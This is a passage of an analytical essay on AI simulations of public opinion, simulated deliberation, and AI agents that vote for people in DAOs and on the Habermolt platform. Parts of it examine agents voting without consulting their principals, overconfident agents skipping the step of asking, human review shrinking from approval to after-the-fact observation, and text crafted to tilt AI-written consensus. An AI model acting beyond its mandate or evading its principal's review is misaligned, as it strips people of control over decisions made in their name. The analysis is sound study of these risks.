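Polling organizations disagree about whether simulated answers belong in their work. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, reports that Gallup is testing them with Simile, the company that three members of Park's research group founded, and is checking the results independently. Simile already advertises a simulation platform anchored in Gallup's panel of real respondents. FiftyPlusOne, a site that combines polls into averages and forecasts, excludes any source that doesn't interview real people, as it explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*.

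The polling company Verasight has tested the method repeatedly. In its 2025 comparison, summarised in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), language models missed the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and for voting intention by between 4 and 23 percentage points. The average error for major demographic groups was about 8 points. About 3 per cent of people answered "don't know", but the best model almost never did. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, then ran four experiments for Verasight on methods popular in the industry. They answered the title's question "Not in any way we've tried". Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that answer, but the Pew Research Center reached a similar one.

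Companies and campaigns are buying simulations despite their poor results. Gizmodo reports that the pharmacy chain CVS plans to question 100,000 simulated people about store layouts and new products. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reports that the start-up Aaru simulated the voters in New York City's mayoral primary using data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. The cofounder, Ned Koh, tells clients, "Do not trust us. Do not trust our model". Even so, The Express Tribune reported that a campaign in California relied mainly on Aaru for its polling.

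Government use is harder to establish. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) says public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to their policies, but it names no agency that does. The PSC, a British consultancy, offers panels of simulated users who score policy options, and says the scores in one pilot closely matched those from a real workshop. One advantage it lists is overcoming people's tendency to give neutral answers. Verasight, however, counted the missing "don't knows" as an error. Such answers would be useful to a council, because residents who have no view yet may still form one.

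The British government's own tool, described in *Consult* (2026), helps officials analyse the responses that real people send to public consultations. It reduces the work of reading those responses, whereas a simulated panel makes it possible to make policy without asking the public. Demand already exceeds capacity, and the government plans to offer the tool to all departments in 2027.

### Deliberation without participants

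Some researchers in deliberative democracy want to simulate discussions as well as opinions. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study an issue together and make recommendations, work well but are expensive and take months. A language model can write a discussion among ten invented participants in minutes. The organiser asks the model for ten personas, asks which viewpoints are missing, and then leads the group through a discussion of its values, the possible policies and the drawbacks of each.

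Advocates suggest using such a discussion to train facilitators, who could interrupt it and see how the participants respond. They also suggest it for emergencies. A health official facing a new virus could simulate a debate about quarantine and travel, and send a summary to the affected communities for comment within three days, so that the real communities have something concrete to correct.

These advocates want simulation to complement human deliberation and consider replacing it entirely undemocratic. They warn that models can stereotype minorities, invent facts and give answers that please the person running them. Simulated participants also gain none of the knowledge or trust in politics that real ones often gain. The advocates therefore want organisers to disclose the model, the prompts and the number of runs. Without that disclosure, an official could repeat the simulation until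 it produced a convenient result. Yet they also propose replacing advisory assemblies with simulations where local governments can't afford real ones, and these governments are the least likely to hold a real assembly afterwards.

Simulated discussion also probably adds little to the model's first answer. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had models predict which interests would gain or lose from AI policies. A single prompt covering all 34 roles, such as chipmakers, gave better predictions than separate agents for each role, and letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own hardly helped. In another test, agents took up a proposed action 5.8 per cent of the time without hearing the proposal, 35.5 per cent after hearing a partner's full argument for it, and 40.5 per cent when the action was only listed as an option. These agents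 represented organisations, not citizens, but the result suggests that simulated participants may change position without having been persuaded.

### How advice comes to decide

A simulation meant to inform policy can come to determine it, even if no one gives it that authority. Suppose the planning office's simulation finds that 62 per cent of residents would approve of the street closure. The simulation took an afternoon and a consultation would take two months, so the office skips the consultation. The simulated figure is then the only one anyone has at the council meeting. Councillors who support the closure can cite it, while opponents have to explain why the council should disregard it. After several such votes, officials might stop bringing forward proposals that score badly. The council would then be following something close to the 60 per cent rule described earlier without having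 adopted it.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that a simulation's output can gain authority once it enters the official record, even if everybody knows the simulation is imperfect. Policymakers refer to it in later decisions, and developers may calibrate new models against it. Questions about who should bear a burden start to look technical, and legislators who can't examine the model have to defer to those who can. eWEEK also warns that simulations could become default decision-makers because they are convenient.

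This is a prediction, and no public body in the cases above dropped a consultation because it had a simulation. The university is the best-documented case, and the evidence from it is mixed. The simulation entered the official record, but the planners criticised it freely and sent its most promising result to a feasibility review. Unfavourable results seem to have faced less scrutiny. When one planner suggested a new gate behind the stage, the team dropped the idea after the simulation showed that it would be less efficient than the other unused exit. That was probably sensible, and the team could return to the idea at any time, but a simulated result was enough to end the proposal.

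The planners also knew the stadium and had watched real crowds leave it, so they could tell when the simulation was wrong. Councillors looking at a percentage have much less to check it against, although they could close the street for one Saturday and see what happens. Evidence of drift would be fairly easy to collect by counting how many consultations an authority holds before and after it buys a simulation, and how often its decisions depart from the simulated result.

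### Preconditions for use

Luo and colleagues want three preconditions met before simulations of whole populations inform important decisions. They give evacuating a large event as one example, because a simulation that helps planners could also help an attacker. WhatIf is therefore a fair test of their proposal, and it only partly meets the preconditions.

The first is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Luo and colleagues want developers to work with the group on the data, check the results against its members' own experience, and state what the model can't capture. Disabled people at the graduation ceremony are such a group. Li and colleagues say they can't guarantee realistic variety among their agents, but they report no checks with disabled attendees. These gaps do little to weaken the finding about the ramp, which depends on the map, but a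 claim about how wheelchair users would behave during a shooting would not have the map to support it.

WhatIf falls furthest short on participation. Under the second precondition, the people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, test the model and interpret its results, not just comment at the end. The emergency planners took part at length, but they are the system's users rather than the people it simulates. The researchers generated the crowd from the planners' estimates of who attends, and neither paper describes students or families helping to design or check it.

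The record on accountability, the third precondition, is mixed. Luo and colleagues ask for a named party behind every important choice, validation that the commissioning party doesn't control, and a way for affected people to contest the result. The WhatIf paper lists the source or assumption behind each modelling choice, the software logs every change users make, and the university's reports record what it adopted. But the developers and the planning team did the checking themselves, and the paper describes no way for attendees to object.

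Luo and colleagues also propose that developers publish "simulation development and deployment reports" and update them with each new use. The reports would cover who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret it, and where it has succeeded or failed in use. The two papers on the university's simulations already provide most of this information, including the failures, so the proposal looks practical, though a company that keeps its model secret would find it harder to comply.

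The preconditions take little account of how a simulation is used. Applied strictly, they could have kept planners from acting on a missing ramp that anyone can confirm by walking around the stadium. They make more sense when the simulated result is the evidence, as with the 62 per cent who supposedly approve of the street closure, because the only way to check that figure is to ask the residents.

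## What turns an adviser into an actor

Councillors who defer to a simulated percentage still cast the votes themselves. Software can cast them only under five conditions. It must be competent enough to finish the task unattended, and it must have access to the means of acting, such as a ballot, a bank account or a digital wallet. It needs a mandate, or at least the absence of a rule against it. It must persist from one decision to the next. Finally, someone must have a motive to remove the human step. By late 2026 the technical conditions largely hold in organisations that vote online, but mandates remain rare and the motive is weaker than the builders of these systems expected.

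### The NEAR Foundation's plan

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, planned the whole transition in writing. It set up House of Stake, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose members vote on rules and spending, with votes weighted by how many of its digital tokens they hold. Members lock up tokens to get voting power, which they can use themselves or delegate.

In May 2025 a House of Stake working group listed what an AI assistant might do, from summarising proposals to "voting autonomously". Two months later, Lane Rettig of the foundation went further with a talk, *H-AI-L to the Chief*. Its announcement described governance as "exhausting and unsexy" and promised an "AI President" so that humans could focus on other things.

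Jack Laing then turned these ideas into a schedule, the NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, with one product for each of three phases.

| Phase | What the agents do | Product | Planned for | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Assist human decisions | Proposal dashboard | Last quarter of 2025 | Alpha version released in 2025 |
| Represent | Vote as proxies | Delegate agent | First quarter of 2026 | No public sign of deployment |
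| Organize | Decide who decides | Manager agent | Second quarter of 2026 | No public sign of deployment |

The dashboard would check each proposal for clarity, completeness and fit with NEAR's mission. The delegate agent would then vote using the same evaluations, so the only difference between the adviser and the actor would be whether a person cast the vote after reading the evaluation. The first delegate agent would not have imitated anyone. Only a later upgrade would have let users adapt a copy with their own private memory.

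The manager agent would have added and removed members of committees and other groups. Laing stressed that it would only choose who made decisions, not make them itself. This is arguably a greater power than voting on a single proposal, because the choice of members affects everything a committee does. The NEAR Foundation's earlier draft of the roadmap had more bluntly described agents that "make their own decisions and coordinate humans". One forum participant replied that coordination should come from the tokenholders and serve them. Laing expected that AI delegates would not hold most of the voting power for years, "if ever".

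The first phase went roughly to plan. In *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)*, Laing and Waugh (2025) released a tool that summarises proposals, points out substantive revisions and answers questions. They also promised a preview of the delegate agent by the end of the year. A participant in the roadmap discussion praised the dashboard but thought it too early to give an agent much voting power, and suggested limiting how much members could delegate to it. The limit never became necessary, because Laing and Waugh reviewed users' feedback and decided to improve the existing features rather than add new ones.

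The agent gradually disappeared from House of Stake's publicity. House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* announced joint research from January 2026 and said that AI delegates were in active development. But the NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* for 2026 lists no voting agent for any quarter, and ranks tasks by how many tokens people might lock as a result. *Farewell and Thanks* records that Rettig left the foundation after about a year. In spring 2026 House of Stake narrowed its mandate to economic policy and published a plan for the rest of the year that doesn't mention AI delegates. Its budget outline covers lawyers, accounts and security, and mentions language models only as a way to access governance data.

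House of Stake is still active. In November 2026 its voters backed a cut in the maximum rate at which the network issues new tokens, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026). Shreves's 2026 review, *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, calls it a credible live experiment in introducing AI gradually. But of the three products, only the dashboard is known to have reached users so far.

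### Competence and access

A delegate agent can be built with existing technology. *DAO Agent*, a tutorial in a preview of NEAR's developer documentation, explains how to build a program that votes. The program repeatedly checks for new proposals. When it finds one, it gives a language model the proposal and the organisation's manifesto, and requires an answer of "Approved" or "Rejected", with reasons. It then sends the vote to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that applies the organisation's rules. It also sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the proposal and manifesto, so that the contract can check that the agent used the right texts.

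That check can't show that the agent voted as any particular person would have, and the best simulations so far still make many mistakes at this. Even the advisory tools had faults at the alpha stage. One tester of NEAR's dashboard asked its chatbot how to create a House of Stake proposal and got generic advice, though the chatbot answered a question about Ukrainian history.

Whether software can cast a vote depends on the institution. In a token-governed organisation, a vote is a digital message signed with a secret key, and software that holds the key can sign as easily as a person can. Many shareholder votes are electronic too. Public elections generally require the voter, or in some countries a named human proxy, to cast the ballot, and AI is still only an adviser there. According to The GovLab's (2026) summary, Beth Simone Noveck told the radio programme *Marketplace* in October 2026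 how voters could use AI to question their own views on ballot issues, "not decide for them".

A legal ban doesn't always stop an agent from acting. If the council had residents vote on the street closure through a password-protected website, a resident could give the password to an agent, and the council might never find out.

### Whose permission counts

Another token-governed organisation, the Arbitrum DAO, did end up with voting agents, which led to a dispute about mandate. In September 2024 it delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens for one year to a pool run by the company Event Horizon. According to L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the purpose was to give influence to capable people who couldn't afford many tokens.

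Event Horizon moved from advice to action in small steps. In October 2024, it announced on its forum AI summaries of proposals and AI-written reasons that voters could select to explain their votes. By December only about 18 people were voting on each proposal, and the company began exploring agents that would vote according to their owners' priorities. It suggested that 500 such agents might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand. It later insisted that each agent should be a proxy for a real person or organisation and not act independently.

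Participation then appeared to rise sharply. A commenter in *Event Horizon Updates* wrote that proposals averaged 16 voters but the latest three had 80 to 90, and asked whether agents accounted for the increase. SEEDGov, which votes on behalf of other tokenholders, noted 187 active agents and wondered who controlled them.

In May 2025 L2BEAT, another large delegate, asked the DAO to decide whether the pool should keep its 7 million tokens, drop to 100,000 or lose them all. Most of the delegates who explained their votes on the forum chose 100,000. Many of them liked the agents as an experiment but objected that Event Horizon had received the tokens to bring in human voters and had changed that purpose without asking. The pool's members also backed the cut, with 189 votes for it, 25 for keeping all the tokens and 3 for losing them all, though agents may well have cast many of those votes.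 Shreves reports that the delegation expired around September 2025 and the DAO did not renew it.

No rule had forbidden the agents, but using them involved two separate permissions, one from the person whose priorities an agent followed and one from the DAO that had lent the votes. Event Horizon may have had the first, but it didn't have the second. The council could face the same problem if residents authorised agents to take part in a consultation it had set up to hear from residents themselves.

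### Persistence and motive

A delegate agent has to be running when a vote opens, which may be months after its principal last thought about it. Memory and a schedule solve the technical side, as on the HABERMOLT platform, but keeping the service running is harder. Shreves lists governance tools that closed within a year, including x23.ai in September 2025 and Tally, which supplied voting software to more than 500 organisations, in March 2026. An agent can also outlast its principal's interest. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), on building HABERMOLT, reports that getting people to return and correct their agents was at least as hard as representing them faithfully. It warns that without those corrections, an agent comes to reflect the company that built its model.

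People usually remove the human step because voting takes effort and seldom changes the result. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, note that this discourages even people who care about the outcome, and that assessing blockchain proposals also takes technical and economic judgement. Delegating to paid human representatives is one remedy, but paying them creates other problems. Beccuti and Schneider model representatives who care only about their pay and the effort of research. When one answer looks likelier from the start, they prove, no payment rule makes it strictly best for representatives to vote for the option they believe is right at every level of effort. Paying representatives only when they vote with a sufficiently large majority works in some cases, though dishonest voting can also remain stable.

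Organisations have their own reason to tolerate agents, even when their members don't much want them, because low turnout is dangerous. If holders vote only 15 per cent of an organisation's tokens, an attacker can win with about 7.65 per cent of the total, as Shreves notes. Many organisations also require a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a decision to count. One delegate in the Arbitrum discussion disliked Event Horizon's turn to agents but still leaned towards leaving it all 7 million tokens, because removing them would make the quorum harder to reach.

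### When an agent should ask

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would do most of a person's voting. He reasoned that nobody has enough attention to study every question a large organisation puts to its members. The agent would use what its user had written to infer how they would vote, and would normally cast the vote itself. If it was unsure and the matter was important, it would ask the user.

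A simple calculation makes this rule precise. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's choice is the one its user would make, *S* the stake, meaning the loss to the user if the agent votes wrongly, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user, measured in the same units as the stake. If the agent votes without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *S*. If it asks, and the user answers correctly, the only cost is *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

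(1 − *p*) × *S* > *c*, or equivalently *S* > *c* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, the agent asks only when the stake is above 10. At *p* = 0.99, the threshold rises to 100. An agent that is certain it is right never asks.

The agent has to estimate *p*, and if its estimate is too high, it may not ask when it should. Suppose the agent is right 70 per cent of the time but puts the figure at 95 per cent. It should ask whenever the stake is above 3.3, but it asks only when the stake is above 20. For a vote with a stake of 15, the true expected loss is 4.5, well above the burden of asking. The agent calculates a loss of 0.75, which is below that burden, so it votes without asking.

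Letting the agent judge the stakes has the same effect. If a shopkeeper would lose 50 from a proposal to close the main street, but the agent treats it as a minor traffic matter worth 5, an agent with *p* = 0.9 calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and doesn't ask the shopkeeper. The true expected loss is 5. The two errors multiply, and neither corrects itself, because an agent that doesn't ask never gets an answer that could prove it wrong. Low and Duys tried emailing each user the position that the user seemed most likely to disagree with. This helps only if the system can tell which of its positions are doubtful.

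Users could instead decide which matters are important enough for the agent to ask them about, such as any spending above a certain sum. The agent could also measure how often it is right by asking about a few randomly chosen votes, including ones where it is confident.

The stake has to be the importance of the whole decision, which seems to be what Buterin had in mind. In a vote with 10,000 participants, one ballot almost never changes the result. If each agent measures the stake by the likely effect of its own ballot, the stake is close to zero and none of the agents will ask before voting. But if they all run on the same model and misread the proposal in the same way, together they could still decide the vote wrongly.

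In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply posted on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, BeTrueCore agrees that turnout is low and power is concentrated, but proposes that people do the voting themselves, under cryptographic secrecy. AI systems could read information but not vote, and nobody would see any results until the system decrypted them all at a fixed hour. The post describes Buterin's agents as voting on their users' behalf but leaves out the step of asking the user, which is the main safeguard in his plan.

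BeTrueCore's concern about social pressure is a reason not to infer people's votes from their writing. People may write what their colleagues want to read but vote differently in secret, and an agent trained on their writing would learn the views they express publicly. But the alternative does little about scarce attention, because each participant would make seven decisions a day, which could take an hour or two. The votes of people whose past ethical judgements had scored well would also carry more weight, so something would have to grade those judgements. The design has no working prototype, and the post is partly inspired by a contested claim that random number generators behaved unusually during events such as the September 11 attacks.

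### From approval to later review

Human control can also shrink without anyone deciding to give it up. A tokenholder whose agent drafts 40 votes a month might approve every draft at first. After a month in which the tokenholder changes only one, reading them all seems wasteful, so the agent votes alone and asks only about exceptions. Eventually those questions become a nuisance too, and the agent votes on everything and sends a monthly summary. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user has gone from approver to observer. The tokenholder can still correct the agent for next month, but this month's votes have counted, and the money they released may be gone.

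The record that makes each new step look reasonable may be worthless. *Exploring Web3 Governance Enhancement through AI*, a post on NEAR's forum, warns that voters may follow an AI system's recommendation blindly. A tokenholder who approves 39 of 40 drafts without reading them gives the agent an agreement rate of 97.5 per cent. If the agent uses this rate as its *p*, with a cost of 1, it will ask the tokenholder only when the stake exceeds 40. If it is right three times in four, it should ask whenever the stake exceeds 4.

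The NEAR Foundation's draft planned for people to withdraw in this way, but agents would gain autonomy only as measurements showed that they were following members' preferences more closely. Agents would debate proposals among themselves and call in humans only if there was major dissent, and humans would keep a veto that no agent could use. The weakness is that agents built on similar models may agree with one another and still be wrong. The final roadmap dropped most of these provisions. Its delegate agent would have voted straight away. Tools for members to inspect and rate its votes afterwards were a possible upgrade, and the plan mentions no stage at which a person approves a vote first.

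An expiry date works against this kind of drift because an agent whose principal has stopped paying attention loses its mandate instead of keeping it by default. Arbitrum's one-year limit had this effect on Event Horizon, and Shreves recommends such limits for future grants.

### Will the transition stall?

Sceptics can point to considerable evidence since 2025. Election law keeps agents out of the most important votes, and even Albania, which gave an AI system the title of minister, later changed course. Where the law doesn't address agents, distrust can still keep them out. One participant in the Arbitrum debate complained that members couldn't see how the agents decided, what values guided them or how they had voted. Another thought that replacing people with AI contradicted the purpose of a DAO.

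Low demand may be the most serious obstacle. By March 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens in House of Stake. Only 139 of them had delegated their votes to another address, and 56 had delegated to someone House of Stake had vetted and endorsed. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence, and it suspended the endorsed delegate role. People who won't delegate their votes to a vetted human seem unlikely to accept software in that role.

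But these figures describe the keenest members. Agents are meant for the far larger number who never lock their tokens, and nobody has measured what those people want. They may not want an agent either, because someone who doesn't bother to vote may not sit through an interview or correct mistakes. At Arbitrum, the push for agents came from a company that had promised participation and couldn't find enough people. Shreves reports that the company's target was 2,625 participants, while only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal.

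The failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Tally served human voters, and its chief executive blamed a change in American regulation for its closure. NEAR's delegate agent stalled because its developers put other work first, not because members rejected it. Most of the Arbitrum delegates who explained their votes were willing to let agents continue with less power. There is evidence of a stall in public elections and wherever a large organisation has to give formal approval, but much less evidence of one among individuals who set up agents on their own. Any tokenholder with some programming skill could adapt NEAR's tutorial. A blockchain normally records which address voted but not whether a person or a program signed, so some of House of Stake's 425 addresses may already be voting through agents.

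## Agents that deliberate and vote for absent citizens

On the deliberation platform Habermolt, every participant is openly an agent acting for a person, unlike in House of Stake. When Low and colleagues reported on it in May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, or about 15 each. The results had no official force, but they are the best public evidence of what happens when people let software take part in political debates without them.

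### One user and her agent

A parent who signs up for Habermolt starts by chatting with her agent. Its instructions are to send short, casual messages with one question at a time, and to save anything meaningful she says about her values. If she says she worries about her son's phone but dislikes officials telling families what to do, the agent selects which of these remarks to keep in its memory of her. Its questions can also affect what she says. Low and Duys give the example of the platform's debate on banning social media for under-15s, where they expect a parent to lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

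A few days later, the agent's timer goes off and it joins that debate, where it writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions require her position in the first sentence and her strongest reason in the second, and forbid hedges such as "however". If its memory doesn't clearly indicate her position, the agent is supposed to write that she has no clear position. It can also read everyone's opinions, propose a statement that the whole group might accept, and rank the statements proposed so far. If she had sent the agent to this debate herself, it would have interviewed her about social media first.

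The platform's weekly email shows her the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent her, with a link to correct it or ask for a rewrite. Another model picks this action by comparing each one with the stored memory. If the memory is wrong about her, an opinion that follows it closely will seem unlikely to misrepresent her.

### How rankings produce a winner

Habermolt uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement, which means comparing statements two at a time. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about the town's main street. "Weekly" would close it to cars every Saturday, "monthly" would close it one Saturday a month, and "slow" would keep it open with a lower speed limit.

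| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Weekly | Monthly | Slow |
| 3 | Monthly | Slow | Weekly |
| 2 | Slow | Weekly | Monthly |

Six agents rank weekly above monthly, seven rank monthly above slow, and five rank slow above weekly, so each statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method resolves this by also counting indirect wins through a chain of statements. A chain is as strong as its weakest win. Weekly beats monthly directly with a strength of 6, while monthly can beat weekly only through slow, with wins of 7 and 5, for a strength of 5. Weekly beats slow through monthly with a strength of 6, while slow beats weekly directly with a strength of 5. Weekly has the stronger result against both rivals, so it wins.

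Suppose an agent proposes that "the town should balance the needs of shoppers, residents and drivers", and all nine agents rank this proposal second. Head-to-head, it beats weekly by 5 to 4, monthly by 6 to 3 and slow by 7 to 2. It wins even though no agent ranks it first and it doesn't tell the council what to do.

Habermolt's treatment of late proposals could produce this result. When an agent adds a statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of the rankings that other agents have already submitted. In a ranking of three, that is second place, so the vague statement could win before any of the nine agents had compared it with the others. The agents can move it when they next run, but Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each debate, which suggests that agents seldom did so.

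Low and Duys report that the process tended to favour bland statements that nobody objected to. They also point out that the method always produces a winner. A winning statement is therefore no evidence that the agents agreed, let alone the people they represent.

### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were to see whether agents expressed their users' individual views. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the highest score. Average similarity was 0.745 for the 766 opinions that Habermolt's own agents had written unattended, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions written after an interview on the topic.

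In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory of their user, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Agents with longer memories did not give more distinctive opinions: the correlation between memory length and an opinion's similarity to the others was slightly positive, at 0.15.

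The most likely explanation is that the model gives its own usual answer when the memory contains little about the topic. Some users connected agents that they ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, but these agents' opinions were just as similar, at 0.747. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulated people, found that a model wrote abstract, uniform answers when it had no description of a person, and more personal and concrete ones when it had a detailed description. The study also found that simulated people who developed their views alone produced largely different opinions from those who responded to one another. About 80 per cent of the opinion groups in each set had no close match in the other.

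The Habermolt comparison is suggestive, but it includes only 33 interview-based opinions. Users who asked for an interview may have had stronger views or chosen topics on which people differ more. The users were also volunteers on an experimental AI platform, and some may really have agreed with one another. Similarity is only a proxy for misrepresentation, since varied opinions could still misstate every user's views. A better test would compare agents' choices with those people made themselves. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class experiment designed this way, in which students voted on ten real shareholder proposals before learning that their answers would be used to test their personal agents.

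Uniform wording wouldn't matter by Jarrett and colleagues' standard if the group's decision stayed the same, but it could on Habermolt, because agents there read one another's opinions before proposing statements. If most of the opinions contain the model's usual answer, that answer will look like common ground.

### Acceptable statements and useful ones

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, using the opinions from ten debates. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the statements for representativeness and actionability. For representativeness, they judged whether each statement fitted an agent's memory and opinion better than one written from a single basic prompt. They rated actionability from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table shows four of the methods, with the OpenAI judge's score first.

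| Method | Preferred to the basic statement | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Single basic prompt | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single prompt asking for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Habermolt: agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Habermolt's method scored highest for representativeness. The researchers had worried that agents would distort their users' views to write winning statements, but methods that separated writing from ranking did worse. The winning statements were of little practical use. The example given for a score of 2 is "AI systems should be transparent and accountable". Instructing the agents to rank vague statements low was evidently not enough to prevent this.

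Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability conflict, because a statement that names a deadline or a responsible body will lose some supporters. Their evidence is mixed. The OpenAI judge gave statements written to be specific much lower scores for representativeness, but the Anthropic judge scored them almost as high as Habermolt's. With ten debates and no ratings from users, the study cannot show which judge was right. The researchers suggest rewriting the winning statement to make it more specific. The agents would then have to rank it again, or the group would end up with a deadline that nobody had approved.

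### Corrections are rare

Users can correct anything their agents do on Habermolt, but only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through the platform's own agents had ever revised one. The lack of revisions is poor evidence that the others consented to what their agents said. Some may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys think people don't check their agents when nothing depends on the outcome. If so, a binding vote might bring more corrections.

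Users' few written complaints show what the agents got wrong. Some users toned down claims, for example by changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions banned hedging, which may have caused some of this exaggeration. Other users added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one said that a passage of expert prose "needs to be simpler". The agents' rewrites sometimes failed too. When a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the model conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. This evidence comes from only 12 exchanges, and about half of the complaints followed a one-off email about actions chosen because they looked risky.

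Correcting an agent's memory changes what the agent does next but leaves its earlier opinions in place. If a mistake has already reached 15 debates, the user has to find and fix it in each one. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues want it to ask, because the two call for different treatment. An opinion that was wrong when the agent submitted it should arguably be corrected everywhere, while one that was right at the time could stand as a record.

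### What people think of being represented

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which people said how they felt about having an agent speak for them. The 746 American participants helped divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three procedures. In one, they debated with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then debated in their place. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

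Speaking for oneself scored highest, at 7.6 out of 10, followed by the agent at 6.9 and the single model at 6.1. Participants rated the agent procedure about as fair as speaking for themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, which matches their satisfaction questionnaire. On the ten-point comparison, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among people, though nobody in the study debated with other humans.

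Most participants agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt that it had been "steamrolled". That complaint points to another problem, since some agents can have more influence than others. In 5,947 debates between agents for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

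This gives users a reason to make their agents stubborn. Participants with less cooperative agents were also keener on having an agent. If everyone did this, much of the advantage would disappear, but the debates would be longer and less cooperative. Users would find it harder to fix differences caused by speaking order or the model. Low and Duys add that someone could enter several agents on Habermolt or push one towards an extreme position. Participants can also use specially crafted text to tilt a consensus written by an AI system, a risk Gudiño-Rosero examines.

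Anthis and colleagues also found that their agents agreed from the start when first asked to draft rules for swarms of AI systems. All 1,000 debates ended at the earliest possible round, so the researchers switched to budgets, where money for one priority has to come from another.

Deliberation is also supposed to change the participants. People's preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent debated for them and 15.4 points after they took part themselves. It is unclear how much of these shifts came from the debate, since people may answer differently the second time anyway. Low and Duys worry that people who always send an agent will lose the habit of arguing things through.

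### How much to tell an agent

Even a very capable agent depends on what its principal chooses to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to work out how much that would be. In their model, two people each want some value *θ*, and the AI model starts from a default guess *μ*. After hearing from its principal, an agent is expected to answer

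*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*,

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the principal reveals more. The group decision is the average of the two agents' answers. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and what they want, plus the cost of explaining themselves.

Suppose two neighbours' agents are deciding how many hours to keep the street closed, and the model's default is 4. In the simple version that Chen and colleagues use for their numerical examples, *λ* equals the share revealed, *a*, and the penalty for revealing it is −ln(1 − *a*).

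- Both neighbours want 7 hours. Each keeps explaining until the benefit of saying a little more, 9(1 − *a*), equals the extra cost, 1/(1 − *a*). This gives *a* = 2/3. Both agents answer 6, so the street closes for 6 hours although both neighbours wanted 7.
- One neighbour wants 7 hours and the other wants 1. The benefit of saying a little more is now 9 for each of them, so 1/(1 − *a*) = 9 and *a* = 8/9. The agents answer about 6.7 and 1.3, and the average is 4, the same as if the neighbours had decided in person.

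People who agree rely on each other to do the explaining, while opponents compete to pull the decision their way. Chen and colleagues prove that the pair's combined loss from the decision itself is never lower with agents than with direct participation. Agents can still be worthwhile if taking part in person is burdensome enough. For the neighbours who agree, the burden of attending must exceed about 2.1 each, the sum of the losses from the missing hour (1) and from talking to the agent (1.1). One person can also gain while the other loses, because an agent with too little information about its principal drifts towards the default, which may be what the other person wanted.

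The model covers two people and a single number, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on real users. But it offers one possible reason why people with ordinary opinions might tell an agent very little, and it suggests that agents' errors will lean towards the AI model's default assumptions.

### Agents for political parties

Political parties also have to combine their members' views. Gudiño-Rosero had his 138 simulated Swiss lawmakers, from six parties, work on party statements about 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. Each agent's position was based on the lawmaker's recorded vote on the proposal, not on a prediction of that vote.

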